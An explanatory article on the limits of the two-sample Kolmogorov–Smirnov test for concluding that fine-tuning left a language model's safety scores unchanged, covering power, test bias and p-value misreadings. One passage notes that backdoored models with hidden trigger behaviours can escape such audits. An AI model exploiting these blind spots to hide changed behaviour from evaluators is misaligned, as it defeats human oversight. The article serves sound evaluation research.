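# Does a non-significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov test show that fine-tuning left a model's behaviour unchanged?

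## The claim, the test and the steps between them

The two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test is a statistical test of whether two sets of measurements could have come from the same distribution. People who evaluate language models use it to compare a model's outputs before and after a change such as fine-tuning, which is further training on new data, usually to make the model better at a particular job. The evaluator collects outputs from the fine-tuned model and a reference model (often the same model before fine-tuning), gives each output a safety score, and runs the test on the two sets of scores. If the result is not significant, the evaluator may conclude that fine-tuning left the model's behaviour unchanged.

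A non-significant Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does not show that fine-tuning left a model's behaviour unchanged. It means only that the scores would be unsurprising if nothing had changed, and they may be just as unsurprising if something had. Concluding that the behaviour is unchanged requires further premises that the test does not supply.

It is reasonable to worry that fine-tuning has changed a model's behaviour. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 on groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and its outputs became more toxic on average. They have in mind a company that keeps fine-tuning an approved model and wants to know about side effects, and a regulator that certified a model and can reach the deployed version only through an interface. Their test is not the KS test, but the KS test fits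 their set-up well. The model produces an output for each prompt, and a scoring function gives that output a number from 0 to 1. The model, the prompts and the scoring function together determine the score distribution, which is how often the outputs receive each value.

For example, an evaluator has 1,000 outputs from each model, all answering prompts from one stated set, and a classifier scores each output for harmfulness from 0 (harmless) to 1. The KS test gives a p-value of 0.40, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the evaluator writes "no change in harmfulness".

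### The KS distance

The test works on cumulative shares. For any score x, let F(x) be the share of the reference model's m scores that are at or below x, and let G(x) be the same share for the fine-tuned model's n scores. Each of these functions is an empirical cumulative distribution function. Plotted, it is a staircase that starts at 0, climbs one step at each observed score and ends at 1. The statistic D is the largest vertical gap between the two staircases:

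D = max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|

Five scores from each model are enough to compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by hand. Suppose the reference model's scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60, and the fine-tuned model's are 0.08, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The two empirical cumulative distribution functions change only at these ten values, so the gap between them stays constant from one value to the next.

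| Score x | F(x), reference | G(x), fine-tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The largest gap is at 0.30. Four of the five reference scores are at or below that value, but only one of the fine-tuned model's five scores is, so D = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

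D is the KS distance between the two samples. The underlying score distributions have their own KS distance, which an evaluator could compute only with unlimited outputs, and D can be very different from it. In an example from an older edition of the documentation for SciPy, the Python library that many researchers use for this test, the code draws 200 numbers from one bell curve and 300 from another centred a hundredth of a standard deviation higher. The KS distance between the curves is about 0.004, but D is 0.103, nearly all of it due to chance in the sampling.

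The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test appeals to evaluators partly because it assumes no particular shape for the distribution. Harmfulness scores seldom follow a bell curve; most outputs may score near 0, with a thin tail stretching towards 1. The test can also detect differences that leave the average unchanged. If a reference model's scores are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.3, and a fine-tuned model has half its scores near 0 and half near 0.4, both average 0.2, but the KS distance is 0.5. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) chose the test for these reasons in *You've Changed*, when they looked for a way to detect that a provider had silently swapped the model behind an interface. The test needs only text samples and a number for each, and it costs far less than rerunning large benchmarks.

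### From D to a p-value

A gap of D = 0.6 is not large when each model has only five scores. The test's null hypothesis, the assumption it may reject, is that the two score distributions are identical. If they are, every way of dividing the ten scores between the two models is equally likely. There are 252 ways to assign five of ten different scores to each model, and 90 of them produce a gap of 0.6 or more. The p-value is therefore 90/252, or 0.36. This is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and the test's other assumptions hold. A gap of 0.8 would give a p-value of 0.08. With five scores per model, the p-value falls below 0.05 only when every score from one model is higher than every score from the other.

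Nobody counts arrangements for thousands of scores by hand. *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) is one of the language-model papers to print the standard large-sample approximation. First rescale D by the sample sizes, λ = D × √(nm/(n+m)), and then

p ≈ 2 × (e^(−2λ²) − e^(−8λ²) + e^(−18λ²) − …)

The terms shrink so fast that the first usually suffices. Setting p to 0.05 gives λ = 1.358, and turning the rescaling round gives the rule for rejecting equality at the 5% level:

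reject when D > 1.358 × √((n+m)/(nm))

With 1,000 scores in each sample, the right-hand side is about 0.061. The evaluator in the example had a D of 0.04, which gives a λ of 0.89 and the p-value of 0.40. At some score, the cumulative shares in the two samples differed by four percentage points, which is an ordinary difference between two samples of 1,000 from the same distribution.

The 0.40 is calculated by assuming that nothing changed, so it cannot be read as a 40% probability that nothing changed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, put this misreading first in a list of 25, which also includes the belief that p > 0.05 means one should accept the null hypothesis. Both misreadings appear in careful work. Dima and colleagues describe the KS test as assigning a probability that the null hypothesis holds, and they write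 of results that "accept" it. The current SciPy documentation is stricter. For two samples drawn from the same distribution, with a p-value of 0.54, the stated conclusion is that "we cannot reject the null hypothesis".

People were treating non-significant results as showing no effect long before language models existed. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings of p-values in every group, including statistics teachers. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimate that 76% to 85% of such articles treat the finding as the absence of an effect, and that only 4% to 8% raise the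 possibility that the study missed a real effect.

Papers on language models draw the same inference. *Layer of Truth* (2025) examined models after further training on text with deliberately planted falsehoods. It cites six non-significant t-tests, which compare averages, on a truthfulness benchmark as support for the claim that factuality "remains largely unaffected". *Nullify* (2026) presents a method for making a model forget chosen training data and uses the KS test to compare the treated model with one retrained without that data. It obtains p-values of 0.96 and 0.58 and concludes that the method restores "distributional indistinguishability".

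### False alarms and missed changes

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can make two kinds of error. It can reject equality when the two score distributions are equal (a false alarm), or fail to reject it when they differ (a missed change).

The evaluator controls false alarms by choosing the significance level, α, before seeing the data. It is the highest false-alarm probability the test allows when the distributions are equal. At 5%, an evaluator who repeatedly compared a model with an exact copy of itself would find a spurious "change" in at most about one comparison in twenty. Lytsy and colleagues stress that this is a long-run rate and does not apply to any single result.

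Choosing α = 5% sets the test's false-alarm rate but not its rate of missed changes. The probability that the test rejects when a particular change has occurred is its power against that change. Power depends on how far the distributions have moved, where along the scale they moved, and the sample sizes m and n. It can be 99% against one change and 10% against another. For some real changes it is below 5%, lower than the false-alarm rate, and statisticians call a test with this defect biased.

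In one experiment by Dima and colleagues, the test missed a real change for a reason that is easy to trace. They scored texts by perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to another language model. As a sanity check, they compared two halves of the output of OpenAI's text-davinci-003, each containing 11,000 texts. The p-value was 0.23, so the test correctly found no significant difference. They then compared 22,000 of that model's texts with a collection in which 1% came from its successor, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The p-value was 1.000, even though there was a real difference.

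The test therefore gave a higher p-value to the pair with a real difference than to the pair without one. It missed the difference because the shift in the cumulative curve was too small. D between the two models' full outputs was 0.365, so changing the mix by one percentage point moves the curve by about a hundredth of that, 0.0037, while the critical value for two samples of 22,000 texts is 0.013. The p-value probably reached 1.000 because the two collections shared most of their texts, which removes the random variation found between independent samples. When the shares differed by four percentage points instead of one, the test did reject, with a p-value of 0.019.

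Larger samples let the test detect smaller differences. The critical value is 0.192 for two samples of 100, 0.061 for two of 1,000 and 0.019 for two of 10,000. The random error in the empirical distribution functions shrinks at the same rate, so any fixed difference between the distributions, however small, eventually exceeds the two combined. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (Maillard and Saumard, 2026) gives a sufficient condition for the test to reach a chosen power, which is that the true KS distance exceeds the critical value plus an allowance for sampling error. Both quantities fall towards zero as the samples grow, so the KS test is consistent, meaning that its power against any fixed change approaches 1.

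This guarantee holds only as the sample size grows without bound, so it gives no assurance about a test with 1,000 outputs per side. It also makes the p-value an awkward measure of similarity, because the same small difference can give a high p-value in a small evaluation and a tiny one in a large evaluation. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), another paper on making models forget, acknowledges that a score defined as a KS p-value "measures detectability rather than magnitude".

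### The argument in four premises

The evaluator's report of "no change" can still be the end of a sensible argument. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. The test did not reject equality of the two score distributions.
2. Had the score distribution changed in a way that matters, the test would probably have rejected.
3. The data meet the test's assumptions.
4. The score, on these prompts, stands for the behaviour of concern.

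Therefore the model's behaviour is unchanged.

People reason like this all the time, and often well. Someone who glances across an empty car park and sees no lorry can safely say that no lorry is there, but the same glance is poor evidence that nobody has dropped a contact lens. "Unchanged" is also a little too strong. Premise 2 covers only changes that matter, so the four premises support at most the conclusion that there was probably no important change.

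Premise 1 is the software's output. The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and that output provides no evidence for or against it. To defend premise 2, an evaluator has to set a margin (the smallest difference that would matter) before looking at the data, then work out the test's power against changes of that size. The premise can be false because the KS test is biased against the change in question, because the samples are too small, or because the change is confined to a handful of very harmful outputs that barely move the cumulative curve.

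As for premise 3, the SciPy documentation specifies two independent samples from continuous distributions. A grader that gives only a few distinct scores does not produce a continuous distribution, and testing both models on the same 1,000 prompts produces paired scores rather than independent ones. Greenland and colleagues point out that a p-value reflects every assumption behind it, so it may be large because an assumption was violated, or because someone selected it for being large.

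Premise 4 lies mostly outside statistics. Even a perfect comparison of harmfulness scores covers only the scores that one classifier gave to answers to one set of prompts. Richter and colleagues acknowledge both limits for their own test. They did not design it to catch highly isolated changes such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. They also say that designing a usable score for deception may still be an open problem.

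## When a real change is harder to detect than no change

Premise 2 of the evaluator's argument is that the test would probably have detected a change that matters. The familiar reason to doubt this is that the sample may be too small. An odder reason is that the test may be biased, a term that needs an exact definition.

A test is unbiased at significance level α if it meets two conditions:

1. When the two score distributions are equal, it rejects with probability at most α.
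2. When they differ, in whatever way, it rejects with probability at least α.

A biased test meets condition 1 but breaks condition 2 for at least one change. It may still detect most changes well. Jurečková and Kalina (2012), in *Nonparametric multivariate rank tests and their unbiasedness*, treat condition 2 as a minimum requirement. If a test breaks it for the change an experimenter cares about, they write, "we can hardly recommend the test to the experimenter". They also note that people who propose new tests have seldom checked whether their tests meet it.

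### Two scores against a known reference

The smallest useful example has two scores from the fine-tuned model and a reference model whose score distribution the evaluator knows completely, perhaps from millions of logged outputs. The evaluator can replace each score with the share of the reference model's outputs at or below it, so that a score higher than 90% of reference outputs becomes 0.90. This doesn't change the test result, because D depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same. On the new scale the reference distribution is uniform, with 10% of its outputs below 0.10 and 50% below 0.50, and its cumulative curve is a straight diagonal line from 0 to 1.

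The test now compares that line with a staircase of two steps, which is at 0 below the lower score, at 0.5 between the two scores, and at 1 above the higher score. Massey (1951), in *The Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test for Goodness of Fit*, gives the critical value for two scores at the 5% level as 0.842. While the staircase is at 0.5, it is never more than 0.5 away from the line, so only two outcomes can produce a gap as large as 0.842. Either both scores are above 0.842, so the staircase is still at 0 when the line passes 0.842, or both are below 0.158, so the staircase reaches 1 while the line is still below 0.158.

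The test therefore rejects only if both scores fall in the lowest 15.8% of the reference distribution or both fall in the highest 15.8%. If nothing has changed, this happens with probability 0.158² + 0.158², which is the intended 5%. If fine-tuning has cut a score's chance of landing in each of these tails to 10%, the probability drops to 0.10² + 0.10², or 2%. The test is then less than half as likely to reject as it would be if the model had stayed the same.

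Only those two shares matter, so other changes are easy to work out.

| Share of fine-tuned scores in the reference's lowest 15.8% | Share in its highest 15.8% | Probability of rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 15.8% (no change) | 15.8% (no change) | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 15.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 20% | 4.25% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% |

The fourth row should worry a safety evaluator. If the score measures harmfulness, that model produces fewer of the cleanest outputs and more of the most harmful ones, yet the test still rejects less than 5% of the time. In the fifth row the test never rejects, even if all the fine-tuned model's outputs get the same middling score. In the last row, the fine-tuned model's scores spread towards both ends, and the test rejects more often than it would if nothing had changed.

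### Gordon and Klebanov's argument

Two outputs are too few to evaluate a model, but with larger samples, too, a real change can be harder to detect than no change. *On a paradoxical property of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov two-sample test* (Gordon and Klebanov, 2010) gives a short geometric argument for this.

The reference is still known and plotted as a diagonal line, but the fine-tuned sample can now have any size n. A band around the line extends c above and below it, where c is the critical value. The test rejects if the staircase leaves this band anywhere. Cumulative shares cannot go below 0 or above 1, so the band's floor is flat at 0 in the bottom left and its ceiling is flat at 1 in the top right. Gordon and Klebanov call the set of all cumulative curves inside the band a ball of radius c centred on the diagonal line.

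Suppose the fine-tuned scores come from another continuous distribution, with cumulative curve A. We draw a second band of the same half-width c around A. The argument has three steps.

1. A staircase built from a sample stays within c of its own distribution's curve with probability at least 95%. This is how statisticians choose c, and the same c works for every continuous distribution. So the fine-tuned staircase stays inside the band around A at least 95% of the time.
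2. If the band around A lies entirely inside the band around the diagonal line, then whenever the staircase is in the band around A it is also in the band around the line, and the test does not reject.
3. Some staircases leave the band around A and still stay inside the wider band around the line. If samples from A sometimes produce one of these, the probability of not rejecting is greater than 95%, and the power is below 5%.

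One band can fit inside another of the same half-width with a different centre because both are cut off at 0 and 1. At the low end of the scale, the floor is already at 0, so lowering the curve lowers only the ceiling and the band gets narrower. At the high end, the ceiling is already at 1, so raising the curve lifts only the floor, which also narrows the band.

Gordon and Klebanov's alternative does both. In the table, u is a value of the rescaled score, and A(u) is the share of fine-tuned outputs at or below u.

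| Range of u | A(u) | Gap between A(u) and the line |
|---|---|---|
| Below c/2 | 0 | u, rising to c/2 |
| c/2 to c | 2u − c | c − u, falling from c/2 to 0 |
| c to 1 − c | u | 0 |
| 1 − c to 1 − c/2 | 2u − (1 − c) | u − (1 − c), rising from 0 to c/2 |
| Above 1 − c/2 | 1 | 1 − u, falling from c/2 to 0 |

The largest gap is c/2, so the KS distance between the two distributions is half the critical value. The fine-tuned model never produces a score in the lowest c/2 or the highest c/2 of the reference distribution. Scores that would have fallen there move inwards to the neighbouring strips, which then hold twice as many, and the middle of the distribution is unchanged.

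The formula holds only if c is at most one half, which at the 5% level requires at least seven scores, according to Massey's table. Any curve that is below the diagonal in the lowest c of the scale, above it in the highest c, and on it in between gives a band that fits inside. Changing only one end is also enough, so a fine-tuned model that has only lost its highest scores can be harder to detect than an unchanged one.

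Gordon and Klebanov say this one-sample bias was partly known before their work, and cite a 1950 note on the test's power by the statistician Frank Massey. In that note, Massey also derived a lower bound on power, which he restated the following year. For large samples, the bound gives a change at least about a 50% chance of detection when its KS distance equals the critical value, and a higher minimum chance when the distance is larger. For example, guaranteeing about a 50% chance of detecting a KS distance of 0.2 takes 47 scores. *The Distribution of the Maximum Deviation Between two Sample Cumulative Step Functions* (Massey, 1951) uses the bound to prove that the two-sample test is consistent.

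Massey states his lower bound on power for changes of any size, but it holds only for KS distances above the critical value, c. For a KS distance of half the critical value, the formula gives a power of at least 8.7%, whereas Gordon and Klebanov's alternative has less than 5%. The formula assumes that the gap lies in the middle of the distribution, where a sample's cumulative share varies most from one sample to the next. That is the worst case for a gap larger than c, because random variation can only bring the gap back under the threshold. A gap smaller than c is detected only if random variation carries it over the threshold, and there is almost no such variation at the very edge of the distribution. Changes that are harder to detect than no change therefore have KS distances below c, where Massey's bound does not apply.

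### The larger sample and the more spread-out model

Real evaluations compare two samples. If one sample is very large, its staircase is practically the same as its distribution's curve, and the two-sample test becomes the test against a known distribution. Gordon and Klebanov point out that, for any fixed size of the smaller sample, the two-sample test is therefore biased once the larger sample is large enough, though they do not say how large that is.

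The hidden change is always one in which the larger sample comes from the more spread-out distribution. The implications for safety depend on which model has the smaller sample.

Take 100 scores against a practically unlimited number. The critical value is about 0.134, and half of it is 0.067.

Suppose first that the 100 scores come from the fine-tuned model, because the evaluator has years of logs from the reference model but has only just finished the fine-tuning. The change that is hard to detect in this case is a loss of extremes. The fine-tuned model no longer produces scores as low as the reference's lowest 6.7% or as high as its highest 6.7%. If the scores measure harmfulness, losing the top end is an improvement, while losing the bottom end means that the least harmful answers have become slightly more harmful. About 13% of the outputs score differently than they would have before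 fine-tuning, so it would be wrong to conclude that nothing changed.

The reverse arrangement is more worrying. A company might have retired the reference model and kept 100 of its scored outputs, while the fine-tuned model has since produced 100,000 in deployment, with scores that are more spread out. About 6.7% of the fine-tuned model's outputs (6,700) can score higher than anything the reference model ever produces, and another 6.7% can score lower, yet the test still rejects less than 5% of the time.

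The data in this second case contain strong evidence of the change. If the two distributions were equal, the chance that none of the 100 reference scores fell in the fine-tuned model's top 6.7% would be 0.933^100, or about 0.1%. An evaluator who had decided beforehand to count the reference scores above that level would find none and reject equality every time. The KS test misses the change because it uses only the largest vertical gap and applies the same threshold at every part of the scale. The gap at the top end is 0.067, which would be very unlikely there by chance but is below the threshold of 0.134.

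How far the power falls below 5% depends on the number of scores. With ten fine-tuned scores and an unlimited reference sample, the critical value is about 0.41, so Gordon and Klebanov's alternative removes the lowest and highest fifths of the range. The test's power against this alternative, calculated exactly from binomial probabilities, is about 3.2%. With 100 scores the shortfall is much smaller. The empirical distribution function can behave differently under the two distributions only in the outer 13.4% at each end, and it very rarely leaves the test's acceptance band there by chance. Adding up those small probabilities shows that the power is less than 0.2 percentage points below 5%. The test is then almost unbiased against this alternative, but it still rejects only about as often as it would if nothing had changed.

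### Large samples and one-sided tests

That shrinkage is general. Song (2008), in *Testing Distributional Inequalities and Asymptotic Bias*, explains that many two-sided tests become unbiased in large samples, and the reason applies to the ordinary KS test. When the sample is large, the gap between the staircase and the line behaves like a random curve with bell-shaped variation around zero. A real change adds a fixed drift to the random curve. A result called Anderson's lemma says that a random quantity of this kind is most likely to stay inside a convex, symmetric region when its variation is centred on the middle of that region. The KS band, which allows gaps of up to c in either direction, is such a region. Any drift therefore makes it more likely, or at least no less likely, that the curve leaves the band. (Song considers changes that shrink in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows.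 Larger changes are no trouble, because the test is consistent and eventually detects them anyway.)

The one-sided version of the test uses the largest gap in one direction only. An evaluator might prefer it when the sole concern is whether harmful scores have become more common. Anderson's lemma does not apply to this version because its region is limited on only one side and so is not symmetric. Song shows that the one-sided test can stay biased however large the sample becomes, and that the changes responsible are not pathological.

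One of Song's examples can be restated in terms of harmfulness scores. An evaluator compares 100 fine-tuned scores with a known reference, using a one-sided test for increases. In the top 30% of the reference's range, the share of fine-tuned outputs above any given level has risen by a little under two percentage points. In the remaining 70%, it has fallen by two percentage points. Although the most harmful outputs have become more common, the test rejects less often than the 5% expected if nothing had changed, according to the large-sample approximation. When nothing has changed, the largest upward gap between the sample and the reference is equally likely to occur anywhere on the scale. Here, fine-tuning lowers the gaps over 70% of the scale and raises them by no more than that over the other 30%, so large upward gaps become rarer overall.

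The problem arises when the two cumulative curves cross. Bubeliny (2011) proves in *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* that, when a change moves the whole curve in one direction, the one-sided test is unbiased at its smallest possible significance level, whatever the sample sizes.

### How extra data can lower power

Gordon and Klebanov's title refers to the paradox that collecting more reference scores can make the test worse at detecting some changes. For a fixed number of fine-tuned scores and a small enough significance level α, the test is unbiased when there are equally many reference scores, so its power against every change is at least α. With a vast number of reference scores and the same α, its power against some changes is below α.

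For example, suppose we have four scores from a fine-tuned model, and fine-tuning has narrowed its scores to a tiny range around the reference model's median. With four reference scores, the 5% test rejects only if all four are on the same side of the fine-tuned ones. Each reference score is equally likely to fall above or below the median, so the probability of rejection is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. As the reference sample grows without limit, half of its scores settle on each side of the median and D approaches 0.5. This is below 0.624, Massey's critical value for four scores against a known distribution, so the power falls to zero.

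The rejections in the small comparison came from luck in the reference sample. Four scores will sometimes all fall on one side of the median, which makes the reference look higher or lower than the fine-tuned model when it is only more spread out. A larger reference sample removes this luck and shows the difference in spread accurately, but the test is not sensitive enough to that kind of difference.

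Switching to another general-purpose test does not necessarily help. Gordon and Klebanov report a similar paradox for the Cramér–von Mises test, which adds up squared gaps along the whole scale instead of taking the largest one. They think samples of very unequal size need a new approach.

With 100 fine-tuned scores, discarding reference outputs until the samples are equal would do more harm than good. It would avoid a bias of less than 0.2 percentage points against Gordon and Klebanov's alternative, but it would raise the critical value from 0.134 to 0.192, so the test would lose power against many ordinary changes. Although the paradox shows that extra data can hurt in particular cases, it is not a general reason to use less data.

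### The most hidden change at the smallest level

Gordon and Klebanov found one change that the test tends to miss. Bubeliny looked for the fine-tuned distribution that the test is least likely to detect, and found a formula for it at very small significance levels.

D cannot exceed 1, and it equals 1 only when the samples separate completely. The strictest possible test rejects only in that case. Only two of the possible arrangements of the scores are completely separated, so the false-alarm probability is

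2 × n! × m! / (n + m)!

For samples of 10 and 11 this is 5.67 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in 176,000.

To find the worst case, Bubeliny wrote the probability of complete separation as an integral over the score scale and minimised it at each point. With m reference scores on the rescaled range and n fine-tuned scores, the minimum is at

A(u) / (1 − A(u)) = (u / (1 − u))^((m − 1)/(n − 1))

The equation relates the odds that a fine-tuned output scores at or below u to the same odds for a reference output. If the reference sample is larger, the exponent is greater than 1 and the fine-tuned scores cluster in the middle. If the fine-tuned sample is larger, the exponent is less than 1 and the fine-tuned scores spread towards both ends. In both cases the larger sample comes from the more spread-out model, as in Gordon and Klebanov's argument. If the samples are the same size, the exponent is 1 and A(u)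 = u, so the hardest case to detect is no change at all, as unbiasedness requires.

A significance level of one in 176,000 is of little practical use, so Bubeliny also ran a simulation at 5%. It paired samples of 10 to 100 scores with samples of 11 to 101. For each pair, it used 10,000 repetitions to estimate how often the test rejected under this worst-case alternative and how often it rejected when nothing had changed. In every reported case the test rejected more often under the alternative, and Bubeliny concluded that the test is not biased against it at the 5% level.

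That conclusion is limited because the simulation tried only one alternative for each pair of sizes, the one that is worst at a far smaller significance level. When the sizes are very different, that alternative is so extreme that a 5% test almost always detects it. With 100 scores against 11, the formula puts more than 96% of the smaller sample's distribution between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the larger one's, and the test rejected about 91 percentage points more often than it did with no change. When the sizes are nearly equal, the alternative is nearly the same as no change. The estimated differences in rejection rate were 0.34 percentage points for 10 against 11, 0.16 for 20 against 21 and 0.01 for 100 against 101. Each has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so it is unclear whether the true differences are above or below zero.

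The simulation did not include the milder squeeze in Gordon and Klebanov's alternative, and their proof covers the 5% level when one sample is large enough. Bubeliny says only that the test can be unbiased for large samples at around 5%, and that the exact relation between sample sizes and level needs more research.

Bubeliny's results also show that the same test can be biased at one significance level and unbiased at another. At the second-smallest possible level, the formula for the worst case has a slightly different exponent, and when the sample sizes differ by exactly two, the worst case is "no change". The test is then unbiased at that level, but with the same sample sizes it is biased at the smallest level. The changes that are harder to detect than no change can therefore differ between levels, so checking the worst case from one level cannot rule out bias at another.

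With tiny samples, these exceptions also occur in the ordinary 5% test. With four scores against four, the test rejects only on complete separation and is unbiased. With four against five, it has the same rejection rule but is biased. With four against six, it also rejects at the next-largest value of D, with a false-alarm probability of 4.76%, and is unbiased again. These results don't give evaluators a smooth rule to apply to larger samples.

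### Equal sample sizes and the steps of D

Many evaluations run both models on the same number of prompts. Gordon and Klebanov proved that, with equal sample sizes, the test is unbiased against every continuous alternative at the smallest possible significance level. For two samples of 100, that level is about 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹, so the theorem does not by itself show that a 5% test is unbiased. They also believe the test is unbiased at every level for equal sample sizes, but no proof or counterexample seems to have appeared since.

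The belief is reasonable, because every bias described above for the ordinary two-sided test depends on one sample being larger than the other. The large-sample argument supports the belief too. But equal sample sizes don't prevent bias in every test. Jurečková and Kalina cite examples in which the two-sided Wilcoxon test, which compares the ranks of two samples, is biased even though the samples are the same size. Nobody has shown or ruled out a bias in the KS test at 5% with equal sample sizes.

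Equal sample sizes cause a different problem that is easy to mistake for bias. With 50 scores from each model, the cumulative shares move in steps of 0.02, so D can only be a multiple of 0.02. Bubeliny gives p-values of 0.0678 for D = 0.26 and 0.0392 for D = 0.28, so no value of D gives a p-value of exactly 0.05. An evaluator who rejects when p is below 0.05 therefore rejects only when D is at least 0.28, and the false-alarm probability is 3.92% rather than 5%.

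Suppose the test rejects 4.5% of the time after some real change. It rejects only 3.92% of the time when nothing has changed, so it detects the change more often than it raises a false alarm, and comparing 4.5% with 5% would wrongly suggest bias. Bubeliny's remedy is to judge bias only at levels the test can attain, or to use a randomised version, which raises the false-alarm rate to 5% by rejecting with a suitable probability when D equals the borderline value.

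The loss from these steps can easily be larger than the loss from true bias. For 100 scores against 100, the smallest D that leads to rejection at the 5% level is 0.20, and the true false-alarm probability is about 3.6%. That is 1.4 percentage points below the nominal level, compared with less than 0.2 for Gordon and Klebanov's alternative with 100 scores against an unlimited reference. For 1,000 against 1,000 the true level is about 4.8%. Samples whose sizes differ by one allow D to take many more values, which brings the true level closer to 5%, but they also fall outside the case that Gordon and Klebanov believe to be free of bias. (Tied scores, which are common when a grader uses only a few values, change the true level again.)

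An evaluator can check whether a particular comparison suffers from bias by simulating it. The simulation should draw both samples at their real sizes, once with equal distributions and once with the suspected change, and compare the two rejection rates. Comparing the second rate with the nominal 5% would confuse bias with the effect of D taking only certain values, which can make the rejection rate differ from 5% even when the distributions are equal.

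## How much a non-significant result can tell us

Suppose an evaluator knows only that the test did not reject, and wants to know whether this counts against some particular change in the score distribution. If that change has occurred, the test fails to reject with probability 1 − power. If nothing has changed, it fails to reject with probability 1 − α. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of non-rejection:

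likelihood ratio = (1 − power) / (1 − α)

The odds of the change after the test are the evaluator's odds before the test multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio below 1 makes the change less likely. The table uses α = 5% and assumes even odds before the test.

| Power against the change | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the change after a non-significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.05 | 51.3% |
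| 3% | 1.02 | 50.5% |
| 5% | 1 | 50% |
| 7% | 0.98 | 49.5% |
| 50% | 0.53 | 34.5% |
| 80% | 0.21 | 17.4% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 5% |

If a test at the 5% level has less than 5% power to detect a particular change, it is biased against that change, and a non-significant result is weak evidence for the change over no change. A significant result is also misleading. Its likelihood ratio is power divided by α, so with 3% power a rejection favours no change over that change by five to three.

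Still, a non-significant result can favour a change over no change by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.95, or 1.053. For Gordon and Klebanov's hidden change, with an unlimited reference sample, the ratio is about 1.02 with ten scores and about 1.002 with 100. Raising the power from 3% to 7% would remove the bias, but a non-significant result would still provide almost no evidence. At 7% power, it would take 109 independent non-significant results to favour no change by ten to one, compared with two at 80% power. Bias refutes the general claim that a non-significant result always counts at least slightly against every change, but low power is the main reason such results provide little evidence in practice.

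The α in the formula has to be the test's actual false-alarm rate. For two samples of 100 tested at a nominal 5% level, that rate is about 3.6%, because D can only take values that are multiples of 0.01 and no cutoff gives exactly 5%.

### The p-value is not the probability of no change

As the likelihood ratio shows, the probability that nothing changed depends on how plausible a change was beforehand and how likely the test was to detect it. A p-value includes neither, so it can't be read as that probability. Dima and colleagues describe it that way, but if they were right, the p-value of 1.000 they obtained after swapping 1% of the texts would mean that all the texts certainly came from one model.

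Their other results give a rough idea of the test's power. They replaced one model's texts with another's in small steps and ran the test on the word counts of neighbouring collections. With 11,000 texts per collection, the test found a significant difference in 97% of pairs whose mix differed by three percentage points and in none that differed by two. The false-alarm rate was probably also close to zero, because neighbouring collections shared most of their texts. A non-significant result in this set-up is therefore strong evidence against a three-point change but no evidence against a two-point change. With 22,000 texts, the test detected 84% of two-point changes but still no one-point changes.

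Greenland and colleagues think such misreadings persist because no interpretation of these statistics is at once simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof.

### Studies too small for the question

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a medical trial that matches the 5% row of the table exactly. It compared two treatments for bleeding from enlarged veins in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that it needed 1,800. Even if the treatments differed by as much as the investigators thought worthwhile, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result. The likelihood ratio of non-rejection was therefore 0.95/0.95, or 1, so non-significance alone gave no information about whether that difference existed. The investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences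 in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

A series of mostly non-significant results can even be strong evidence of an effect when taken together. Altman and Bland describe 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. Only five were significant, yet the trials together showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Suppose each trial had 20% power. The 19 non-significant results would then have a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.04, and the five significant ones a combined ratio of 4⁵, or 1,024. Multiplying the two gives a ratio of about 39 to one in favour of an effect, based only on which trials were significant. A company that compares each new version of a model on 100 prompts and records each non-significant result as "no change" could make the same mistake as the doctors who were slow to adopt those drugs.

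### Power calculated after the test

An evaluator who gets a non-significant result might then calculate the test's power, which depends on the change assumed. A popular choice is the difference seen in the data, which gives the "observed power". Hoenig and Heisey (2001) explain in *The Abuse of Power* why observed power adds nothing, and list 19 applied journals with articles that advocate power calculations after an experiment.

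Hoenig and Heisey's example is a one-sided test of an average. Once the significance level is fixed, the p-value determines the observed power. At the 5% level, a p-value of 0.05 gives an observed power of 50%, a p-value of 0.20 gives 21%, and a p-value of 0.40 gives 8%. Observed power therefore rises as the evidence against the null hypothesis gets stronger. Anyone who takes high observed power as support for "no effect" will find more support in a result that just missed significance than in one with a much larger p-value. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

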